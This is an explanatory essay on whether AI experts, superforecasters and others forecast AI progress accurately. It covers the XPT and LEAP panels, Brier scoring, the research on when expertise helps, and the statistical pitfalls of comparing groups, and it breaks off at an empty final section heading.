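# Whether AI research expertise makes for accurate forecasts about AI

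## The groups who forecast AI and how their accuracy is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use them, and what good or harm will follow. Governments, companies and investors plan around these forecasts, which come mostly from people who work in or near the field. But working in the field may not make a person good at predicting it. Since 2022, researchers have asked experts and outsiders the same questions about AI, and the outcomes of a few of those questions are now known.

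In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people forecast, asked experts and superforecasters when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Superforecasters are generalists with a top record in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts came closer, but they also thought it very unlikely, and a single question can't show which group will come closer on the next one.

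### Who makes the forecasts

Academic AI researchers publish and test methods, and they know from their own experiments which approaches have stalled. Industry researchers do similar work inside companies, where they also see systems months before the public does and may know how much computing power the next one will get. Company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have access to this information across their whole firm. They also decide what the firm spends, so their forecasts partly state its plans, and investors will hear those forecasts.

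AI safety specialists work on the technical or policy side of preventing harm from advanced AI. They claim to have thought longer than anyone else about how powerful systems could go wrong. Economists know how fast firms adopt new technology and how adoption affects output and wages. Someone could be right about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and badly wrong about how many offices will be using it, so it is necessary to specify what an expert is an expert in. The usual term for someone with professional knowledge of the subject a question is about is "domain expert".

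Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting record, not their knowledge of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts as a superforecaster anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The IARPA tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, its questions were generally geopolitical and looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. By contrast, many of the AI questions people argue about are technical, look decades ahead, and draw forecasts close to zero.

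Members of the public have no special claim at all, and researchers include them mainly as a yardstick.

These categories overlap. A safety specialist may work for an AI company, and professors move to industry and back. Murphy and colleagues had to recategorize some experts they had found through academic papers, because those experts worked elsewhere by the time they enrolled.

### How to score a forecast

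Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe such contests as a level playing field that shows which people, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities on which topics. That takes questions with a definite answer, and a rule that turns a probability and an answer into a number. The most common rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

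Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 means complete certainty in the wrong direction, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

In an invented example, Ana forecasts an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain medical exam by December, and Ben forecasts 40%. If a system passes, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If none does, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.16. By the same rule, the experts' IMO forecast scores about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

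(One trap when comparing studies: the IARPA tournament used the original version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no". On a yes-or-no question that doubles every number, and the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

Squaring the gap has a purpose. Suppose Ana privately believes the chance is q and announces p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

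She can't change the last term, and the other is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. If the rule used the gap itself instead of its square, she would do best by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest forecasts a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues base their panel's accuracy prizes on such rules.

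The same arithmetic shows how slowly differences in skill become visible. Suppose that many unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 70% while a slightly worse one always says 60%. The better forecaster leads by an average of only 0.01 per question, but on any single question she gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes well over 300 questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error. After 38 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead roughly one time in four. Bigger differences in skill show up sooner, but studies of AI forecasting have only dozens of settled questions, and detecting a difference this small takes hundreds.

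Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

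That 30% is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened before. Good forecasters often start from a base rate, but some AI questions don't have one. For example, there are no past arrivals to count for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

A median aggregate is the middle forecast of a group, which researchers treat as the group's single forecast. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median combines forecasts quite well in many settings. A claim that "experts expect" something usually refers to this median, which can hide wide disagreement. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' group thought generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

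### The two panels

Much of the evidence that sets AI experts beside superforecasters comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among its 169 participants, but another of the institute's posts lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Not all of the experts specialized in AI, because the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

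Participants first made forecasts alone, optionally giving written reasons. They then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote the best case for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. In a separate survey alongside the tournament, college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions.

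The XPT had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they were designed to compare accuracy over the short, medium and longer term, using the years 2024, 2030 and 2050, and some questions run to 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions. The next set resolves in 2030.

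The participants were an unusual group. Readers discussing the announcement quoted the tournament's full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in risks from AI. One of these readers also put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The remaining expert forecasts therefore come from people who agreed to debate existential risk for months and did not drop out.

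The second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a repeated survey and deals only with AI. It began in June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues plan to run it every month for at least three years, with five or six questions each time. Their count of people who completed at least one of the first three surveys looks like this:

| Group | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors; the median respondent has 7,100 citations |
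| AI industry employees | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Mostly staff of think tanks and institutes such as RAND and Brookings |
| **All experts** | **339** | |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Recruited through Good Judgment Inc., the firm that keeps the list |
| Public | about 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

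Company leaders aren't listed as a separate group, so they can be compared with the panel only through what they say in interviews and essays. Safety specialists aren't listed separately either. Only 20 of the 76 people in the "industry" group work at the five companies named.

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who responded with those they had invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of respondents, so the people with the most inside information were the least likely to share their views. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a category the researchers defined broadly enough to include anyone working mainly on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for both shifts, and their main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can't correct for any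 difference in views between the lab employees who replied and those who didn't.

Superforecasters also spent more time on each LEAP survey, with a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for members of the public. If they turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may explain some of the difference.

The panel has now run long enough to show people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, which was the first to revisit a question from the original survey.

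### Differing in belief and differing in accuracy

A survey can show how much groups' forecasts differ as soon as it closes, but comparing the groups' accuracy requires waiting to see whose forecasts were closer to what happened. Reports on AI forecasting often confuse disagreement with a difference in accuracy, usually by treating the gap between experts and everyone else as a measure of how much the experts know or how alarmist they are.

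The best-known XPT result records what forecasters believed and doesn't measure their accuracy. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These forecasts haven't been scored, and they probably never will be in a useful way. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, the 6% forecast will score 0.0036 and the 1% forecast 0.0001, which is almost no difference.

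Most of the disputed forecasts about AI have no score yet, most obviously because their dates are still far off, but also because of their wording. A forecast of "human-level AI" can't be scored until someone specifies how to tell whether it has arrived. It is hard to find a test that everyone accepts, so survey designers sometimes ask forecasters to predict a person's verdict instead. One XPT question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists; experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. One LEAP question is what share of the panel will say in 2030 that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. Using opinion to settle a question that an outside fact can't settle is called intersubjective resolution. Such questions do get an answer, but a forecaster can score well on them by knowing the judges well.

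A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if it happens. A count of settled AI questions taken in 2025 or 2026 will therefore include too many on which progress was fast, and will make forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are. In one example from late 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) of programming problems. The median expert said 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, though one reader pointed out that this was a small sample, with five problems solved out of fifteen. The IMO question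 also closed early with a "yes", so the experts' lead on it still counts, but for less than a lead on questions that all had the same deadline and have all reached it.

Murphy and colleagues propose identifying the people who are most accurate over the short run and looking at what they believe about the long run, rather than waiting for long-run forecasts to resolve. This would work if skill at near-term questions carried over to distant ones, but nobody has shown that it does for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate participants on the 38 resolved XPT questions held similar views about this century's dangers, with correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk it examined.

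## When knowing a field makes for better forecasts

Psychologists had compared experts with amateurs and with simple formulas for decades before anyone ran such a test on forecasts about AI. Their results can look contradictory. Experienced nurses sometimes notice a dangerous infection in a newborn before blood tests come back positive, yet researchers have found poor judgement among experienced stockbrokers and clinical psychologists.

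The best-known explanation of when expertise helps is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successful hunches of people like fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his studying professionals' mistakes. They expected to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed about when professionals' hunches are likely to be right and when they are likely to be wrong.

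### Regular environments and prompt feedback

On one account, intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, a fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because it resembles others he has seen.

Knowing a field improves forecasts only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues are reliably linked to some outcomes, which Kahneman and Klein call high validity. The person also needs long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein rate medicine and firefighting as fairly high in validity. They rate the future price of a single company's shares close to zero, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

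An environment can be regular and still very uncertain. Luck decides many hands of poker, but the odds stay the same, and good players learn them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches appeared to be correct.

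Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met these conditions, because a wrong hunch feels much like a right one. People tend to feel sure when their information fits together well, even if they have little of it.

Experts can lose accuracy by applying their knowledge inconsistently. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge beyond the clinicians' own, but they applied it the same way every time, which the clinicians did not. Across 136 comparisons of human judgement with formulas or other mechanical methods, mostly in psychology and medicine, the mechanical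 method did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people who answer a long survey about AI presumably do some deliberate reasoning too. But that reasoning starts from a sense of what is plausible, and forecasters who never learn the outcomes can't correct that sense.

An earlier review had asked which professions meet the conditions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that the researchers who thought badly of experts had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who thought well of them had mostly studied stable subjects such as physics. He argued that this difference in subject matter explained why they disagreed. His comparison runs roughly like this:

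| | Experts did well | Experts did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Professions (examples) | Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| What they judge | Mostly things, which stay the same | Mostly behaviour, which changes |
| The task | Repetitive, easy to split into parts | One-off, hard to split into parts |
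| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |

Nurses, physicians and auditors have shown skill at some of their tasks but not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge a firm's unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Success with products can also make the analyst confident about shares. Kahneman thinks this happens often with long-range judgements, because professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term work but learn of their long-term errors late and can easily explain them away.

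Weather forecasters' accuracy depends heavily on what they are forecasting. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed human forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found them highly accurate. The forecasters beat the computer model then in use and did about as well as a simple regression. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and according to Kahneman and Klein, forecasters do worse with hail. When deciding whether to trust a forecast, it may therefore be more useful to know what it is about than who made it.

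### What Tetlock found about political experts

Politics does poorly on most of these criteria. Political outcomes depend on human behaviour, and wars and revolutions happen too rarely for anyone to practise forecasting them. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the study people cite most often against experts, is about politics.

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years, ending in 2003, and asked each of them about events both inside and outside their own field. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner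 give about 28,000 in a discussion introduced by Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The larger number probably counts each question's three probabilities separately.

Tetlock scored calibration and also discrimination, meaning how well a forecaster separates the things that will happen from the things that won't. He compared the experts with several rivals:

- Giving every outcome equal odds, which he likened to a chimp throwing darts. The experts beat this, but only just.
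- Simple extrapolation, which assumes that things will go on as they have been going. This did slightly better than the experts, and proper statistical models also beat them.
- Undergraduates at Berkeley. The experts beat them easily.
- "Dilettantes", who did about as well as the specialists.

Overconfidence alone can explain why people who know a lot about politics could barely beat equal odds. Suppose an expert puts 80% on one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others. Adding up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, where lower is better, she scores 0.06 when her favourite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't. Equal odds score 0.67 every time. If her favourite happens 55% of the time, which is far better than the one in three she would get by guessing, she averages 0.69 and does worse than equal odds. Had she put 55% on her favourite and split the rest evenly, she would have averaged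 about 0.60 and beaten them.

Tetlock considers overconfidence the main finding of *Expert Political Judgment*. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he gives the 2016 US election as a later example. The best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, and the most overconfident gave her 95% or more. One election can't show that 70% was the right number, but the higher forecasts received about twice the scoring penalty when she lost. The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock's finding that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

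Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking affected their accuracy. He borrowed the names "foxes" and "hedgehogs" for two such styles. Foxes, who drew on many theories and sources, consistently predicted better than hedgehogs, who fitted events into one big idea.

People often summarise the book as showing that experts do no better than anyone who reads the newspaper. In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock traces the comparison to a lunch in Berkeley in the late 1980s, when his companion guessed that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of *The New York Times*. The book makes a similar suggestion, and Kahneman and Klein wrote that Tetlock's experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers.

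But the dilettantes, a term Tetlock doesn't define until the last appendix, were trained too. Gavin Leech, a researcher who checked the book in 2022, reported that its main experiment compared PhD-level specialists in a region with PhD-level specialists in something else. So an expert on the Soviet Union, for example, did little better on Soviet questions than an expert on another region. The only novices were the undergraduates, who did much worse than both groups. On this evidence, knowledge of politics helps a lot up to some level, and further specialisation adds very little.

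The economist Bryan Caplan, who has often defended experts against public opinion, raised another problem on Econlib (2005). Tetlock tried to avoid questions his experts would find dumb, which excluded those on which experts had already reached a solid consensus, where outsiders would be most likely to go wrong. Two years later, also on Econlib, Caplan complained that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimp, meaning a random guesser. The design gives some support to the second complaint, because the questions had already divided economic growth into three sensible ranges, so a random guesser couldn't propose anything silly.

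Caplan's objection limits what the book shows. Experts could know much that outsiders don't and still disappoint on the questions they argue about among themselves. But those are the questions people want forecasts for, since a tournament isn't needed to find out what experts already agree on. Replying to Caplan in 2005, the economist Robin Hanson called the idea a fine hypothesis and hoped someone would test it.

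Tetlock doesn't think his results justify ignoring experts. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he calls that dangerous and warns against letting scepticism turn into "know-nothingism". He says political experts ask insightful questions and imagine possible futures, but thinks they go wrong when they act as if they can also predict which future will happen.

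### Whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

Tetlock's next large study was the Good Judgment Project, which he helped lead. It recruited thousands of volunteers for the IARPA tournament to find people who could forecast better. Each year its researchers grouped the new superforecasters into teams. The superforecasters kept doing well in later years, which wouldn't happen if they had only been lucky.

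OODA Loop's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* quotes researchers who found that forecasters tended to be more accurate if they were open-minded and good at spotting patterns, especially if they also knew about politics. Training in probability and working in teams also helped.

Superforecasters became famous for the claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified files. The columnist David Ignatius published the number in *The Washington Post* in November 2013, apparently after a leak, and it spread widely. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), for example, repeated it as a comparison between a team of about sixty superforecasters and professional CIA analysts.

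People usually cite an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues for this claim. Leech and Yagudin closely examined the paper's comparison in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on outcomes and the price served as the forecast. Goldstein and colleagues compared this market's accuracy with that of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from August 2013 to May 2014. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

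That method, called All Surveys Logit, took the latest forecasts from a selection of the project's volunteers and gave more weight to volunteers with a good record, relevant expertise or a promising psychological profile. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing.

Extremizing can improve a forecast a lot without anyone learning anything new. Suppose five people each give an event a 70% chance. Their average is 70%. But if each of them relies on partly different evidence, all the evidence together should support a higher number. One way to allow for this is

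adjusted odds = (average odds)ᵃ

with a greater than 1. Odds of 7 to 3, squared, become 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score drops from 0.09 to 0.02. If it doesn't, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.71, so a statistician has to tune the exponent on questions whose answers are known (the 2 here is only an illustration).

The analysts' forecasts got no such treatment. Their market weighted each person's view by how much they bet, and Leech and Yagudin think that thinly traded markets like this one generally do worse than a well-combined poll. Two other results in the paper support them. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers performed about as well as the analysts when they used a prediction market of their own, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Washington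 think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it. They also averaged each question's score over the days it was open, which lets a forecaster gain by overstating the chance of a yes. Questions with a deadline close early only if the answer is yes, so each day's forecast counts for more in that case. The project rewarded its poll forecasters on this score, while both markets used a rule without this flaw.

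The most famous number about superforecasters comes from a pool made up mostly of ordinary volunteers. Leech and Yagudin first wrote that Goldstein had shown superforecasters beating the intelligence community. A reader, Tim Oliver, objected that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin resisted at first, partly because members of the Good Judgment Project had described the result the same way in a 2017 paper. They corrected their post after a representative of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. They added that they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

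Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. replied that most of the research in Leech and Yagudin's review didn't include superforecasters, which made it hard to draw any conclusion about them. He also rejected the idea of a contest between superforecasters and experts, and said that using both together gives the best results. His first point is fair, but it applies equally to the 30% claim, which his company's website had cited Goldstein's paper to support.

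It's also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting as experts. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in the same discussion that analysts specialise, while the questions covered a wide range of subjects. An analyst who knows the politics of the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Ruhl also suspected that people with access to secret information give it too much weight.

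The market also differs from what intelligence agencies normally produce, which is written reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner asked five analysts to read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, and concluded that the market was significantly more accurate. Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, so the study may have measured the analysts' forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports.

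Secret information sometimes does lead to better forecasts, and practice at forecasting is not much of a substitute for it. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable, and later very high. Leech and Yagudin note that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion. This is only one event, though, and the agencies described the risk in words that can't be scored for accuracy.

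After reviewing all the studies they could find, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies that tested forecasters against experts. In several of those, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few experts to make a good combined forecast. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues on disease, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

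### Experiments, COVID-19 and long-range politics

Three further tests suggest that the answer changes with the kind of question.

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment in which online workers earned money by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. They varied the incentives, for instance by changing the pay or giving money to charity. They asked 208 experts in economics and psychology, who worked in the experiment's subject area, to predict how hard people would work under each of 15 schemes. They also asked students and online workers to make the same predictions.

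As a group, the academics predicted the amount of effort more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the schemes. Academics with more citations, a higher rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate than other academics. Averaging worked much better than picking a distinguished professor, because the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. DellaVigna and Pope could also identify non-experts who outperformed the academics from their accuracy on some of the other schemes.

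Although this field has plenty of data to learn from, academics seldom write down a prediction before they see a result, so they get little feedback on their forecasting. Slate Star Codex Abridged instead attributes the skill to a general ability to think clearly, which high intelligence and scientific training partly predict. On that view, it hardly matters which science somebody trained in. The writer admits that this explanation doesn't fit the results of the MBA students, who ought to have had the same ability.

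Leech and Yagudin report that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting how many COVID-19 cases and deaths the United States would have by certain dates, and that one of the earliest warnings came from an anonymous user of the site. But a large crowd has an advantage over a small panel regardless of what its members know, and Leech and Yagudin complain that studies often fail to account for group size or for how often each group updates its forecasts. In the study they consider best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

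Their 3% figure appears to come from the same project. The forecasting company Hypermind tracked experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both across 217 questions about infectious disease. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and the experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better at it than most of their colleagues. Even so, the result suggests that knowledge of disease helped people who knew how to turn it into probabilities.

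Long-range forecasts should be the hardest case. Kahneman and Klein wrote that long-term political forecasting must fail because history is too complex. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) tested a milder version of this view in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They chose topics on which change is slow and rare, and used forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

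In one study, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts. A plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can follow, while borders often change after a sudden collapse. So Kahneman and Klein went too far in calling the task impossible, since some things remain partly predictable for decades and specialists can know more about them. But the study deliberately used slow-moving subjects, and the result may not carry over to a field that changes from month to month.

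### Conditions under which expertise should help

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler see a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but appears only under identifiable conditions. For forecasting, the evidence supports roughly the following conditions, and questions about AI vary widely in how well they meet them.

- The outcome follows from something regular or slow enough to learn about. Temperature and weapons programmes qualify, and share prices don't.
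- The expert has made this particular kind of prediction many times and soon found out whether it was right. Years of doing other work in the same field may add confidence without adding accuracy.
- The expert knows something that a well-read outsider can't look up. Good generalists read what specialists publish, so public knowledge gives the specialist only a small lead.
- The expert can turn knowledge into probabilities without claiming too much certainty. Experience in forecasting seems to help with this, as it did for the disease experts.
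- The expert is free to say what they believe. Leech and Yagudin suspect that professional duties and fear for a reputation sometimes prevent this, for instance when a funding agency has to sound hopeful about its own bets.

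## How to test whether one group forecasts AI better than another

These conditions suggest where AI experts should have an advantage, but only scored forecasts can show whether they do. Comparisons between groups of forecasters easily go wrong, as the one behind the 30% claim about superforecasters did. AI adds another difficulty because so many of the questions depend on the same factor, the speed of progress.

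### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should decide who belongs to which group before they see any forecasts. Many people fit two categories, such as an engineer who works on safety at an AI company, and researchers who sort them afterwards can accidentally do so in a way that makes one group look better. Comparing many groups also raises the chance of a false positive. Five groups make ten pairs, and testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold gives well over a one-in-five chance that some group will look significantly better than another, even if all five are equally good. So researchers should also name the main comparison and the scoring rule in advance.

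Both groups should answer the same questions at about the same time. An OpenAI model reached the LEAP experts' 2030 forecast for a programming benchmark within weeks of the survey closing, and anyone who answered after that would have had a large advantage on that question.

Equal information is harder to arrange, since knowing more is part of being an expert. Someone choosing whom to consult wants to know whose forecasts are better, even if the advantage comes from reading and contacts. To find out *why* one group is better, researchers have to even out the information, for example by giving a random half of each group the same briefing.

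Forecasters can also copy one another. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that language models may seem to match human forecasters because they have read the human forecasts. They mention a question on the betting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Superforecasters also read such sites. If a superforecaster looks up what AI researchers expect and reports something close to it, the superforecaster and the researchers will score about the same, but that wouldn't mean the researchers' knowledge was useless.

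Incentives measurably affect accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to forecast outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy, while others knew the $100 prizes would be awarded at random. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 with the accuracy prize and −0.34 without it. Seventeen superforecasters took the same survey and scored −0.87. But they got $25 for taking part instead of $5, and their median time was 135 minutes, compared with about 41 for the others competing on accuracy. It's impossible to tell how much of their lead came from skill rather than the extra time.

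Crowd size matters because averaging makes forecasts more accurate, as it did for DellaVigna and Pope's academics. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking a median in the XPT improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than any difference between the groups of participants. A fair test therefore doesn't compare one group's median with another group's individuals, and it takes medians from crowds of equal size. LEAP has 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so a fair comparison would repeatedly pick 60 experts at random and score their median.

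The test should also compare both groups with simple baselines. If the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 55% now, a "no change" forecast for next year is 55%, and a straight line gives 70%. The line reaches 100% two years after that, so it is more sensible to extend the trend in the odds, which gives 69% next year and 80% the year after. Without such baselines, one group could beat the other without anyone noticing that both did worse than a simple extrapolation. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

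### Why forty questions may count for five

Suppose each of n questions gives an estimate of how far one group is ahead of another, and the chance errors in any two of these estimates have a correlation of ρ. If each estimate has a variance of σ², their average has a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With unrelated questions it would be just σ²/n. So n correlated questions are worth only as much as this number of unrelated ones, called the effective sample size:

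n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four questions whose errors correlate at 0.6 count for 4/2.8, or about 1.4 independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps. Ten count for about 1.6, and even a thousand count for no more than 1.67. If the correlation is only 0.2, forty questions still count for fewer than five.

The 0.6 is an assumption, but a high number is plausible for AI benchmarks. Four of the XPT's questions were about competition mathematics, a broad multiple-choice exam, reading comprehension and the Mathematical Olympiad. The same companies were improving the same kind of system on all four, so anyone who underestimated large language models would probably be wrong on all of them for the same reason.

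Telling a forecaster who always says 70% from one who always says 60% takes hundreds of independent questions, and such questions are scarce. In a simulation that a Metaculus employee ran for *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a standard test could tell a perfect forecaster from a clearly worse one less than half the time, even with 100 unrelated questions. In reply to a reader, the author said that being consistently off by something like ten percentage points matters, and that standard tests struggle to detect even that.

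The formula also applies to people. If experts' errors correlate at 0.3, five experts are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, fifty to 3.2, and five hundred to 3.3. A difference in group size is therefore a serious problem when one group is tiny, but a minor one when both have dozens of members.

### Telling skill from optimism

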